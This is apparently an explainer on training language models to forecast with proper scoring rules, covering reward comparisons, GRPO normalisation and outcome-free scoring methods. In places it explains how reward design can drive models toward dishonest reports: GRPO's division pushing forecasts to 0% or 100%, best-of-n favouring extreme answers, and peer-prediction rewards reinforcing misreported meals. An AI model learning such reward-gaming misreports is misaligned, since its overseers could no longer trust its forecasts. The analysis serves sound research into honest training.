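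AlphaBet still fell well short of the crowd. The trained model typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds as much probability as the crowd did, up from about half before training.

### One model, five scoring rules

Most of these experiments used the Brier score, but in theory the best report is the same under every strictly proper rule. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

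They trained gpt-oss-120b five times, changing only the reward. Each run used the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions written from news reports, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two, called Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family of rules that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts nearly all of its weight near 50%.

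All five rules penalise a misreport, but by very different amounts at different points on the probability scale. The table compares two reports that are both 10 points too high, 15% when the belief is 5% and 60% when the belief is 50%.

| Rule | Expected cost of the first misreport, relative to the second |
|---|---|
| Beta(2,8) | 28 times as large |
| Log | 2.5 times as large |
| Brier | the same |
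| Spherical | about half |
| Beta(8,8) | about 1/275 |

After training, each model answered 965 new questions five times. In the results below, "ranking" measures discrimination as the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. The last column gives the average answer length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.

| Reward | Log score | Brier score | ECE | Ranking | Length |
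|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 72.5% | 663 |
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 74.1% | 454 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 75.1% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 73.5% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 73.7% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 73.7% | 2,692 |

Every rule improved the model. Training with the Brier score lowered the loss by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031), while the first four rules differed from each other by only about 0.003 at most. Beta(8,8) did worst, and the model trained with it wrote by far the longest answers, although none of the rewards depended on length.

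The two leading rules, log and Brier, did not consistently produce the best model by their own measures. Each did at first, but the pattern disappeared when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with both rules three more times.

| Average of three further runs | Log score | Brier score | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with log score | −0.5126 | 0.1651 | 0.043 | 74.0% |
| Trained with Brier score | −0.5242 | 0.1662 | 0.066 | 74.0% |

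The log-trained models now had a slightly better average Brier score than the Brier-trained models. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the best four rules in the first comparison. The ranking of the rules also changes when one answer per question is counted instead of five. Beta(2,8) then narrowly had the best Brier score, and the log score came fourth. The only accuracy difference that held in every repeat was in the log score, where the worst log-trained model narrowly beat the best Brier-trained one.

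### Did the rules teach different habits?

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three parts. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is how closely the forecasts follow what will happen. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as giving 20% one time and 40% the next on the same evidence. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative figure means training made that part worse.

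| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the total gain under every rule. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", and all the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one. Much of what they learned may therefore have been that events in such questions usually don't happen. This is useful on similar questions, but closer to relabelling Clara's forecasts than to understanding the news better. The gains could shrink on questions with a different share of "yes" outcomes.

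The difference between log and Brier seems more reliable than the rest of this table, because it also appeared in the three repeated runs. Training with the log score produced steadier forecasts, while training with the Brier score produced more informative but more variable ones. If that difference is real, combining several answers should help the Brier-trained model more, because random variation partly cancels out. This happened in the first comparison, where taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

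Rules with the same best report can have different effects because a model with limited training makes errors, and each rule penalizes some errors more than others. Beta(8,8) gives a model almost no reward for distinguishing 5% from 15%. Most of the questions concerned unlikely events, so this probably explains the poor calibration.

The size of each update also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an event happens after three rollouts gave it probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%. The best and worst rewards differ by 1.61 under the log score and 0.15 under the Brier score. If the forecasts were instead 40%, 50% and 60%, the differences would be 0.41 and 0.20. The log score thus gives a learning signal about four times as strong for the surprise as for the more even question, while the Brier score gives a slightly weaker one. Strong signals from surprises discourage rash forecasts of 2%, which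 may be why the log-trained models were better calibrated.

The same property could make training erratic. In its article for Thinking Machines, Mantic reported that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggested that this was because Brier rewards have a fixed range. This is compatible with the finding by Turtel and colleagues, who measured the finished models, whereas Mantic described the course of training. Turtel and colleagues also limited all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible log score for a valid forecast was −6.9. This may have removed most of the instability. Mantic doesn't say whether it used such a limit, and it published no figures for the comparison.

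For a developer choosing a reward today, the log score with a limit looks at least as good as the Brier score, but the evidence comes from one base model and one set of questions. Three of the five scoring rules had only one run. All five used the same training settings, which may have suited some rules better than others.

The comparison also can't show how much strict propriety matters, because every rule in it was strictly proper. Most of the other experiments compare a trained model only with its untrained version, so part of the gain might come from practice at forecasting, whatever the reward. The correctness-only run by Chandak and colleagues is better evidence of the effect of strict propriety.

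### How good are AI forecasters now?

AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best humans on the kinds of questions used in tournaments. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still each outscored every AI system.

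Results are similar on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster. In an earlier report by the institute, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (*How well can large language models predict the future?*).

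The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are racing against people who "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

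On Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so this problem doesn't arise. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both.

Market prices are harder to beat. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on its market questions, so they can easily score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the records of 527 forecasters up to August 11. Among those with enough results to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about leading models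 from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, but found that superforecasters added information beyond the price in the one round with published human forecasts.

These findings make the profit in the 2025 Polymarket simulation look less impressive, though they don't directly contradict it. The simulation included thinly traded markets, where a price may reflect only a few people's opinions.

Scoring-rule training does not explain most of the success of AI forecasters. Mantic's system beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast in autumn 2025 using general-purpose models with no special training in forecasting. Cassi's system searches for information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model produce the final number. After its autumn 2025 tournament for AI systems, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers and concluded that when everyone uses leading models, the surrounding software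 makes a much larger difference. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

Developers often keep their methods secret, so it isn't known how many of the top systems contain a model trained on real outcomes. At least one company uses such models. Torchcast, which had the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it combines commercial models with ones it has trained itself. Lightning Rod Labs (2026), the company behind the Polymarket and five-rule experiments, announced that month that its model Foresight-v3 had ranked fourth on the main leaderboard. Foresight-v3 is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, but the company didn't explain in the announcement how it trained the model.

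## Can the training method undo an honest reward?

Turtel and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and the start-up Mantic all rewarded their models with a form of the Brier score, and all left out the same step of standard GRPO when training their best models. If that step is included, the honest forecast may no longer be the model's best one, even though the reward formula is strictly proper.

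GRPO doesn't use the raw reward. It first turns each rollout's reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The standard deviation measures how far the group's rewards typically lie from their average, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

### Why subtracting the average is harmless

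Subtracting the group's average reward works like paying Dana her own score minus Emil's. One rollout's forecast can't change the others' rewards, so honesty stays optimal. The average also includes the rollout's own reward, which shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. With four rollouts, the update is three quarters of its full size. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) derive this for yes-or-no questions in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, and Ye and colleagues extend it to questions with more outcomes.

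*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes an exception for right-or-wrong rewards. The model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. In the remaining groups, the average reward overstates the model's success rate on hard questions and understates it on easy ones. This matters little for forecasts, because two different probabilities almost never earn the same score.

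### Why dividing by the spread is not

In the earlier example, four rollouts forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% when the evidence supports 70%. Under the Brier score, the standard deviation of their rewards is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies the rewards about three times as much when the event happens.

| Forecast | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with it |
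|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The 90% forecast goes from last place to first. The Brier score normally discourages it with a large loss when the event doesn't happen, but the rewards vary widely in that case, so dividing by their spread shrinks the loss.

We can work out where this leads. Let the rollouts cluster closely around a forecast p, with a small standard deviation s, and let q be the true chance given the evidence. Near p, raising a forecast slightly increases the reward by 2(1 − p) times the change if the event happens, and reduces it by 2p times the change if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the rewards is therefore about 2(1 − p)s in the first case and 2ps in the second. Dividing by these amounts has the same effect as changing the odds of the event, meaning the chance that it happens divided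 by the chance that it doesn't. The model now does best by aiming at

target odds = q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p)

If p and q are both 70%, the target odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 84%. So training pushes a model away from the honest forecast even after the model has found it. If the cluster moves to 84%, the target rises to 93%, and if the cluster moves to 93%, the target rises to 97%. The target is above the current forecast whenever the true chance is above 50%, and below it whenever the true chance is below 50%, so repeated updates push the forecasts towards 100% or 0%.

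When the forecasts are tightly clustered, the advantage is the forecast's distance above the group's average forecast, in units of s, with the sign reversed if the event doesn't happen. This gives the same incentive as the linear score, under which the market's forecaster did best by saying 100%. Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't help, because the two slopes are in the ratio (1 − p) to p under all of them. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when a group has only two rollouts, the division preserves only which one scored higher.

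### How far to trust the approximation

The formula assumes a small spread. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that the target weights each outcome by its true chance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome (plus ε). Substituting the two small-spread values gives the formula above. The four rollouts are not tightly clustered. The exact standard deviations give a target of 87.3%, and the approximation gives 87.5% when p is set to the rollouts' average of 75%.

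The general result still assumes a large group and fixed evidence. It also describes only the next update, because the target changes as the model changes.

If the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale, the two standard deviations are equal and the distortion disappears. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation of an event with a 70% chance, GRPO's advantages were nearly right when the model's forecasts were evenly spread. They favoured overconfident forecasts once the forecasts clustered around 70%, and did so even more once the model was already overconfident. The distortion can therefore be small at the start of training and grow later.

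With more than two outcomes, the division can also make a model less confident. Suppose three candidates have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and all the rollouts give the third candidate 25% but differ slightly in how they split the rest. A rollout that gives the first candidate a higher chance than average will score above average if that candidate wins, below average if the second wins, and very slightly below average if the third wins. Under the Brier score, these differences cancel out in expectation. The division makes them equally large, and the rollout has a 60% chance of scoring below average, so training moves probability from the first candidate to the second.

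### Why developers divide at all

GRPO became popular for mathematics and programming problems, where an answer is right or wrong and the division does much less harm. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that on such problems GRPO maximises a rescaled version of the chance of a correct answer. The rescaled version rises whenever the chance does, so the best answer stays the same.

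The rescaling changes how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the rescaling for large groups as 2 arcsin √c, where c is the chance of a correct answer. This curve is steepest where c is near 0 or 1. A small improvement on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time. This extra weight may be useful for hard problems.

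### What happened when researchers removed the division

Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts. All three algorithms used the log score as the reward.

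Their first test was a simulation without a language model. The 10,000 questions were divided into 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen chance of "yes". A simple program had to learn which whole percentage to forecast for each category. In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells, and the outcomes came from a laboratory experiment. "Ranking" again measures discrimination.

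| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | Ranking, simulation | ECE, genes | Ranking, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 69% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 82% | 0.036 | 72% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 82% | 0.040 | 72% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 82% | 0.038 | 72% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it, as the formula predicts. A developer who checked only the hit rate would have missed the problem. If any forecast above 50% counts as "yes", all four algorithms were right 75% of the time in the simulation and 67% or 68% of the time on the genes.

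The gene comparison is a little unfair to standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec tested the other three models at the point in training where they did best on validation data. They tested the GRPO model at the same point, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, because they wanted to see where its forecasts would settle. Stopping earlier would probably have given a better GRPO model.

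Turtel and colleagues saw the same tendency on Polymarket questions. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. The model trained with standard GRPO was asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. It reasoned that this was extremely unlikely and then answered 0.000. An honest forecaster also gives extreme forecasts when one outcome is very likely, so these percentages alone don't measure calibration.

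The strongest evidence from real events comes from AlphaBet, in which Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division, under both the Brier and log scores, and kept everything else the same.

| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Malformed answers, of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
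| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with the division was worse than no training. Malformed answers, which got the worst possible score, account for roughly half of the Brier difference between the first two runs but none of the difference between the last two. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, removing the division still improved both scores significantly. The accuracy of the model's top prediction did not change significantly. The division mostly harmed calibration, and the models trained with it were too confident.

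Standard GRPO doesn't always end in overconfidence, though. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis by Amit Levy, models trained on the outcomes of past events ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributed this to the noise in single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping the division and thought it had weakened these results. But the division should push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so it probably isn't the main reason the models answered 50%.

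Removing the division can cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) describes small models trained to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used the correct format 76% of the time after standard GRPO and never after GRPO without the division, although its accuracy was about the same. Turtel and colleagues found that their model trained without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for this when they trained on the larger set of questions, and the problem became less common. In that run, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

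Chandak and colleagues removed the division to make training more stable. When all the rollouts give nearly the same answer, their rewards hardly differ, and dividing by a very small spread turns trivial differences into large updates.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's text becomes too different from that of a reference model, usually the model before training. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps the writing coherent, but it also pulls the model's forecasts back towards the reference model's.

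Suppose the original model's forecasts on a question centre on 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the honest forecast is 70%. If the penalty applied only to the forecast, the best balance between the Brier score and the penalty would centre on 66% with a penalty weight of 0.005 and on 69% with a weight of 0.001. Real penalties apply to the whole text, so the size of the effect is harder to predict.

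The penalty didn't prevent overconfidence in the experiments above. Bereket and Leskovec gave it a weight of 0.001 in the gene test, and Turtel and colleagues started with 0.005 on Polymarket. Turtel and colleagues also kept resetting the reference to the current model, which slows drift but doesn't tie the model to its starting point. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) argues that on mathematics problems the penalty can't target growing confidence in wrong answers, because it also restrains growing confidence in right ones.

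When Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules, they dropped both the division and the penalty. They dropped the penalty because it makes the model trade forecast quality against staying close to the reference. AlphaBet had no such penalty either.

### Clipping, rounding and malformed answers

PPO and GRPO usually clip their updates, which limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the probability of any piece of text. This seems harmless, because when Bereket and Leskovec made ten updates per batch in their simulation, ECE without the division was 0.005 under both a normal limit and one 200 times tighter.

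Limits on the log score need more care because they can reward dishonest forecasts. Developers set a floor to avoid infinite penalties. Ye and colleagues raised the forecast probability of the actual outcome to 0.1% whenever it was lower, and proved that the resulting score is no longer proper. A forecast of 0% then earns the maximum score if the event doesn't happen and a limited penalty if it does, so its expected score is higher than an honest forecast's whenever the forecaster believes the probability is below about 0.27%. Levy used a floor of −5 on the reward when training towards market prices. If the reward came from outcomes instead, that floor would raise the threshold to about 1.8%.

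The five-rule comparison instead limited the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9%, regardless of the outcome, so honesty remains optimal for every belief in that range. The Brier score needs no floor.

Models often have to choose from a fixed list of values, such as whole percentages. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best choice is then the allowed value just above or just below the true probability, though not necessarily the closer of the two. If a model's estimate is 4% and it can output only 0% or 10%, the better choice is 0% under the Brier score and 10% under the log score.

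Tan and colleagues also designed strictly proper rewards that penalise overconfidence less than an equal amount of underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Models trained with these rewards tended to err in the direction that was penalised less, even though honest reports still had the highest expected reward.

Penalizing malformed answers usually doesn't undo an honest reward. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster never expects to lose more than 0.25, so a malformed answer that loses 1 is always a worse choice. Ye and colleagues prove that a format penalty leaves the best forecasts unchanged as long as the model can express them in the required format.

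A bonus for good writing is riskier. The program that checked for gibberish in the Polymarket experiment could also reward the quality of the explanation. If such a program gives higher scores to explanations that sound confident, the bonus becomes a small approval reward.

### Picking the best of many

Some developers sample many rollouts, keep the one with the highest reward and train the model to imitate it. This is reasonable when answers are either right or wrong, but with forecasts it makes only their rank matter, not the size of their rewards. Of the four rollouts above, the 90% forecast has the best score if the event happens, and the 60% forecast has the best score if it doesn't. Over many such questions, the model would learn to say 90% about 70% of the time and 60% the rest of the time. It would not learn to give the honest forecast of 70%, because that forecast never has the highest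 reward.

Rewarding a whole group of rollouts for its best forecast encourages opposite, extreme forecasts instead of honest ones. If an event has a 70% chance and two rollouts both say 70%, the group's best Brier loss averages 0.21. If one says 0% and the other says 100%, it is always zero. A tipster uses the same trick when he names a different horse to each group of customers, so that one group gets the winner.

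Gao and colleagues show that GRPO's subtraction of the group average also stops being harmless when one rollout's reward depends on the others. If every rollout receives the group's best score, the subtraction cancels the reward, so the model learns nothing from it. If a rollout earns more for each groupmate it beats, the subtraction strengthens the competition, by a third in a group of four.

No published experiment seems to have measured how selecting the best rollout affects a forecasting model's calibration. In the closest test, Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions with the same variety of opinions as the public. The reward included a penalty for giving the same answer as another rollout. With two rollouts per question, both received the same penalty, so it cancelled out when their rewards were compared, and the model collapsed onto the majority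 answer. Its squared error against the real distribution of opinions rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they instead credited each rollout with what it added to the group's total reward, the error fell to 0.08.

Developers also choose among finished models, or among versions saved during training. Thinking Machines tested each model in its public recipe at nine points. Choosing the version with the best score doesn't change the reward during training, but an overconfident version can score best by luck. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one version predicts 70% while another predicts 80%. The overconfident version will have the better Brier score about 22% of the time over 50 independent questions, and about 3% of the time over 256. The recipe has 256 validation questions, but some concern the same event, such as whether each team will win a match, so luck matters more than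 it would with 256 independent questions.

Testing the chosen version on new events, as Ye and colleagues did, gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy but doesn't correct a bad choice. Taking the median of several forecasts avoids rewarding extreme forecasts for being lucky, because the median is calculated without using the outcome.

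## What can be rewarded when the outcome is noisy, late or never known?

Suppose an organiser compares two forecasters on a list of independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One honestly says 70% every time, and the other always says 60%. The honest forecaster's Brier loss is 0.07 lower when an event happens and 0.13 higher when it doesn't. The honest forecaster therefore has the better average only if more than 65% of the events happen, and on a short list the share is often smaller than that.

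| Questions | Chance that the 60% forecaster has the better average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 230 | 5% |
| 400 | 1% |

The organiser would need about 660 questions for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number needed, so telling 70% from 65% with the same chance of success would take about 2,600.

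Forecasts that change over time give the organiser more evidence for judging forecasters. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) treats competing models as Kelly bettors who bet against each other whenever they update, and judges them by how their bankrolls grow. In simulations, this generally identified the correct model more reliably than average Brier or log scores did. The organiser can also compare models before the event is over, although until then a model's standing depends partly on the other models' forecasts.

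In training, this kind of luck slows learning but doesn't change which forecast earns the most on average. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that random errors in the reward don't change the average update of a basic reinforcement learning algorithm if they average zero. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that language models already learn to write from similarly noisy feedback. Training sometimes penalises a good prediction of the next word because the author made a typo, but such accidents average out.

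Errors in recording outcomes don't average out. If 10% of the recorded results are wrong, events with a 70% chance will appear to happen 66% of the time, and a forecast of 66% will score best. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that models trained on mathematics problems became steadily less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the training data rose.

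Averaging also requires outcomes, which aren't always available. The market organiser may want to know whether a roof would have brought in more customers last year, or whether the market will still exist in 2080. Nobody can check the first answer, or check the second in time to pay today's forecasters. The organiser can still compare forecasters' answers with each other.

### Predicting the other forecasters

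*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups and paying each person for a forecast close to the other group's median. This method needs no outcomes for the questions it scores, unlike WOMAC, which also scores people against other forecasters but needs outcomes to find the accurate ones. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, careful research is a good way to predict what that group will say.

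But people can also win by agreeing on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Serious modelling would give 500 million, a quick search 100 million, and no work zero. Nobody gains by departing from whichever of these answers everyone expects. If they know that one of the three always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they can win only by answering 500 million.

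Even hard-working forecasters may have a reason to hide what they know. Suppose the common expectation for economic growth is 2%, and a forecaster with private evidence of 6% honestly expects 4%, halfway between the two. This forecaster also expects the other group's private evidence to centre on 4%. If the others report honestly, they will go halfway from 2% towards their own evidence, so their median will be about 3%, and the forecaster's best report is also 3%. If the others reason the same way, their median will be about 2.5%, and the process continues until everybody says 2%.

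Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fits this example. Waggoner and Chen showed that paying two people for agreement brings out only what is common knowledge between them. Karger and colleagues' own model gives a more hopeful answer because it assumes the forecasters start with no common expectation. It also assumes they care somewhat about the truth. In the growth example, if all the forecasters care as much about accuracy as about the prize, the one whose evidence points to 6% will report about 3.3%.

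To remedy this, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose public evidence supports a forecast of 40%, and an untranslated article would raise it to 70%. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the team will almost certainly find it, and a forecaster who has read it does best by reporting nearly 70%. If each has only a 1% chance, the team has about a 40% chance of finding it, and the forecaster's best report falls to about 52%.

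### Tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, for the end of the month. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In one group the prizes went to the people whose predictions were closest to the real outcomes, in another to those closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and in the third to people drawn at random.

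The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored against outcomes, −0.52 for people scored against the panel and −0.34 for those whose prizes depended on luck. When the researchers assessed the whole range of values that people considered likely, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better.

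This shows that a good panel can stand in for the outcome. But the panel members were competing for a prize based on how well they predicted the real outcomes, so they still had a reason to predict them accurately. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups have only each other to predict.

A second study came closer to that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19, both as things stood and under each of 13 policies. The teams had no contact with each other, but their rankings of how many lives the policies would save in 2020 correlated at 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

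Agreement between the teams didn't make them right. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was just under 379,000. The policy rankings are harder to check. A later study supported their view that restrictions on large gatherings were among the less effective measures. But they had ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

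*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for questions about long-range risks to humanity. Researchers can't check those forecasts for decades, so a mistake that forecasters share could last a long time.

### Paying for evidence about someone else's report

An organiser can avoid rewarding simple agreement by asking people what they observed and working out what each observation implies about what other people observed. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) calls this method peer prediction.

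Suppose the market has a new food stall. Half of new stalls are good and half are poor. A good stall pleases 85% of its customers and a poor one pleases 45%. A customer who has a bad meal should think the stall has a 79% chance of being poor, but the next customer still has a 54% chance of being pleased. If the organiser pays customers for agreeing with each other, this customer does best by falsely reporting a good meal.

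With peer prediction, the organiser turns each customer's report into a probability forecast of another customer's report. If the first customer reports a good meal, the forecast gives a 71% chance that the other will also report a good one. If the first customer reports a bad meal, that chance is 54%. The organiser then pays the first customer the log score of the forecast, plus a constant if needed to keep payments positive.

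| Report after a bad meal | Payment if the other reports "good" | Payment if the other reports "bad" | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.76 |
| "Bad" | −0.62 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

A customer now does best by answering honestly, even if they expect to be in the minority. They don't have to calculate anything, but they must trust the organiser's calculation and believe that the other customer will be honest.

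If all customers report a good meal whatever they ate, each gets −0.34, whereas they would average −0.63 if everyone were honest. A customer who admits to a bad meal while the others lie gets −0.62, so nobody gains by being the only honest one. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison customer at random after the reports are in, and looking for suspicious patterns. They also suggest subtracting another customer's payment from each person's, which fixes the total so that they can't all gain by lying, though a customer who alone admitted to a bad meal would still lose by it.

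The same problem could arise without any plan to collude if developers used these payments as rewards to train a language model. Suppose the model's rollouts stand in for the customers. Once they misreport more than about a fifth of bad meals as good, "good" earns the higher reward even after a bad meal. Training would then make the misreports more common. Rollouts from one model are also likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with separate sources.

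Peer prediction requires the organiser to know how one person's observation relates to another's. A website can estimate this from thousands of past ratings. Estimating it is much harder for a question such as whether a particular government will fall, because forecasters hold different kinds of evidence and there may be few similar cases.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to score answers without knowing the outcome. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, and people are also paid for predicting the others' answers accurately.

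The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. At the food stall, customers who ate badly expect 46% of the others to report a bad meal, while those who ate well expect 29%. If the stall is poor, 55% of honest customers will report a bad meal, but the geometric average of their predictions, which Prelec's formula uses, will be about 37.5%. The score for "bad" is the logarithm of the actual share divided by this average, or 0.38. If the stall is good, only 15% will report a bad meal and the average prediction will be about 31%, so "bad" scores −0.73.

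A customer who had a bad meal thinks the stall is probably poor, so reporting "bad" earns 0.15 on average and reporting "good" earns −0.19. The organiser doesn't need to know what share of stalls are good. But the method assumes many respondents who would draw the same conclusions from the same experience.

False answers can still score as well as true ones. If everybody swapped "good" and "bad" in both their answers and their predictions, everyone's score would stay the same, because the formula treats the two words alike. One person who went back to telling the truth would then score worse. Such a swap is unlikely among strangers. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, which found that the method made people more honest in online surveys.

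### How much does a known probability help a model?

A developer who knew the true chance of each event could penalize a model by the squared distance between its forecast and that chance. The best forecast would be the same as under the ordinary Brier reward, but the feedback would be much less noisy. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% would always score 0.01 higher than a forecast of 60%. When the reward uses the outcome instead, the difference is +0.07 if the event happens and −0.13 if it doesn't. The expected difference is still 0.01, but the average over 84 events is typically off by about 0.01.

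Amit Levy tested the effect of this noise in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* by training three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version received a larger reward the closer it came to the correct answer. The second version's reward depended on its distance from a number drawn at random, either 0 or 100. The correct answer set the percentage chance of drawing 100, so if the answer was 40, there was a 40% chance of drawing 100. The third version received a reward only for using the right format.

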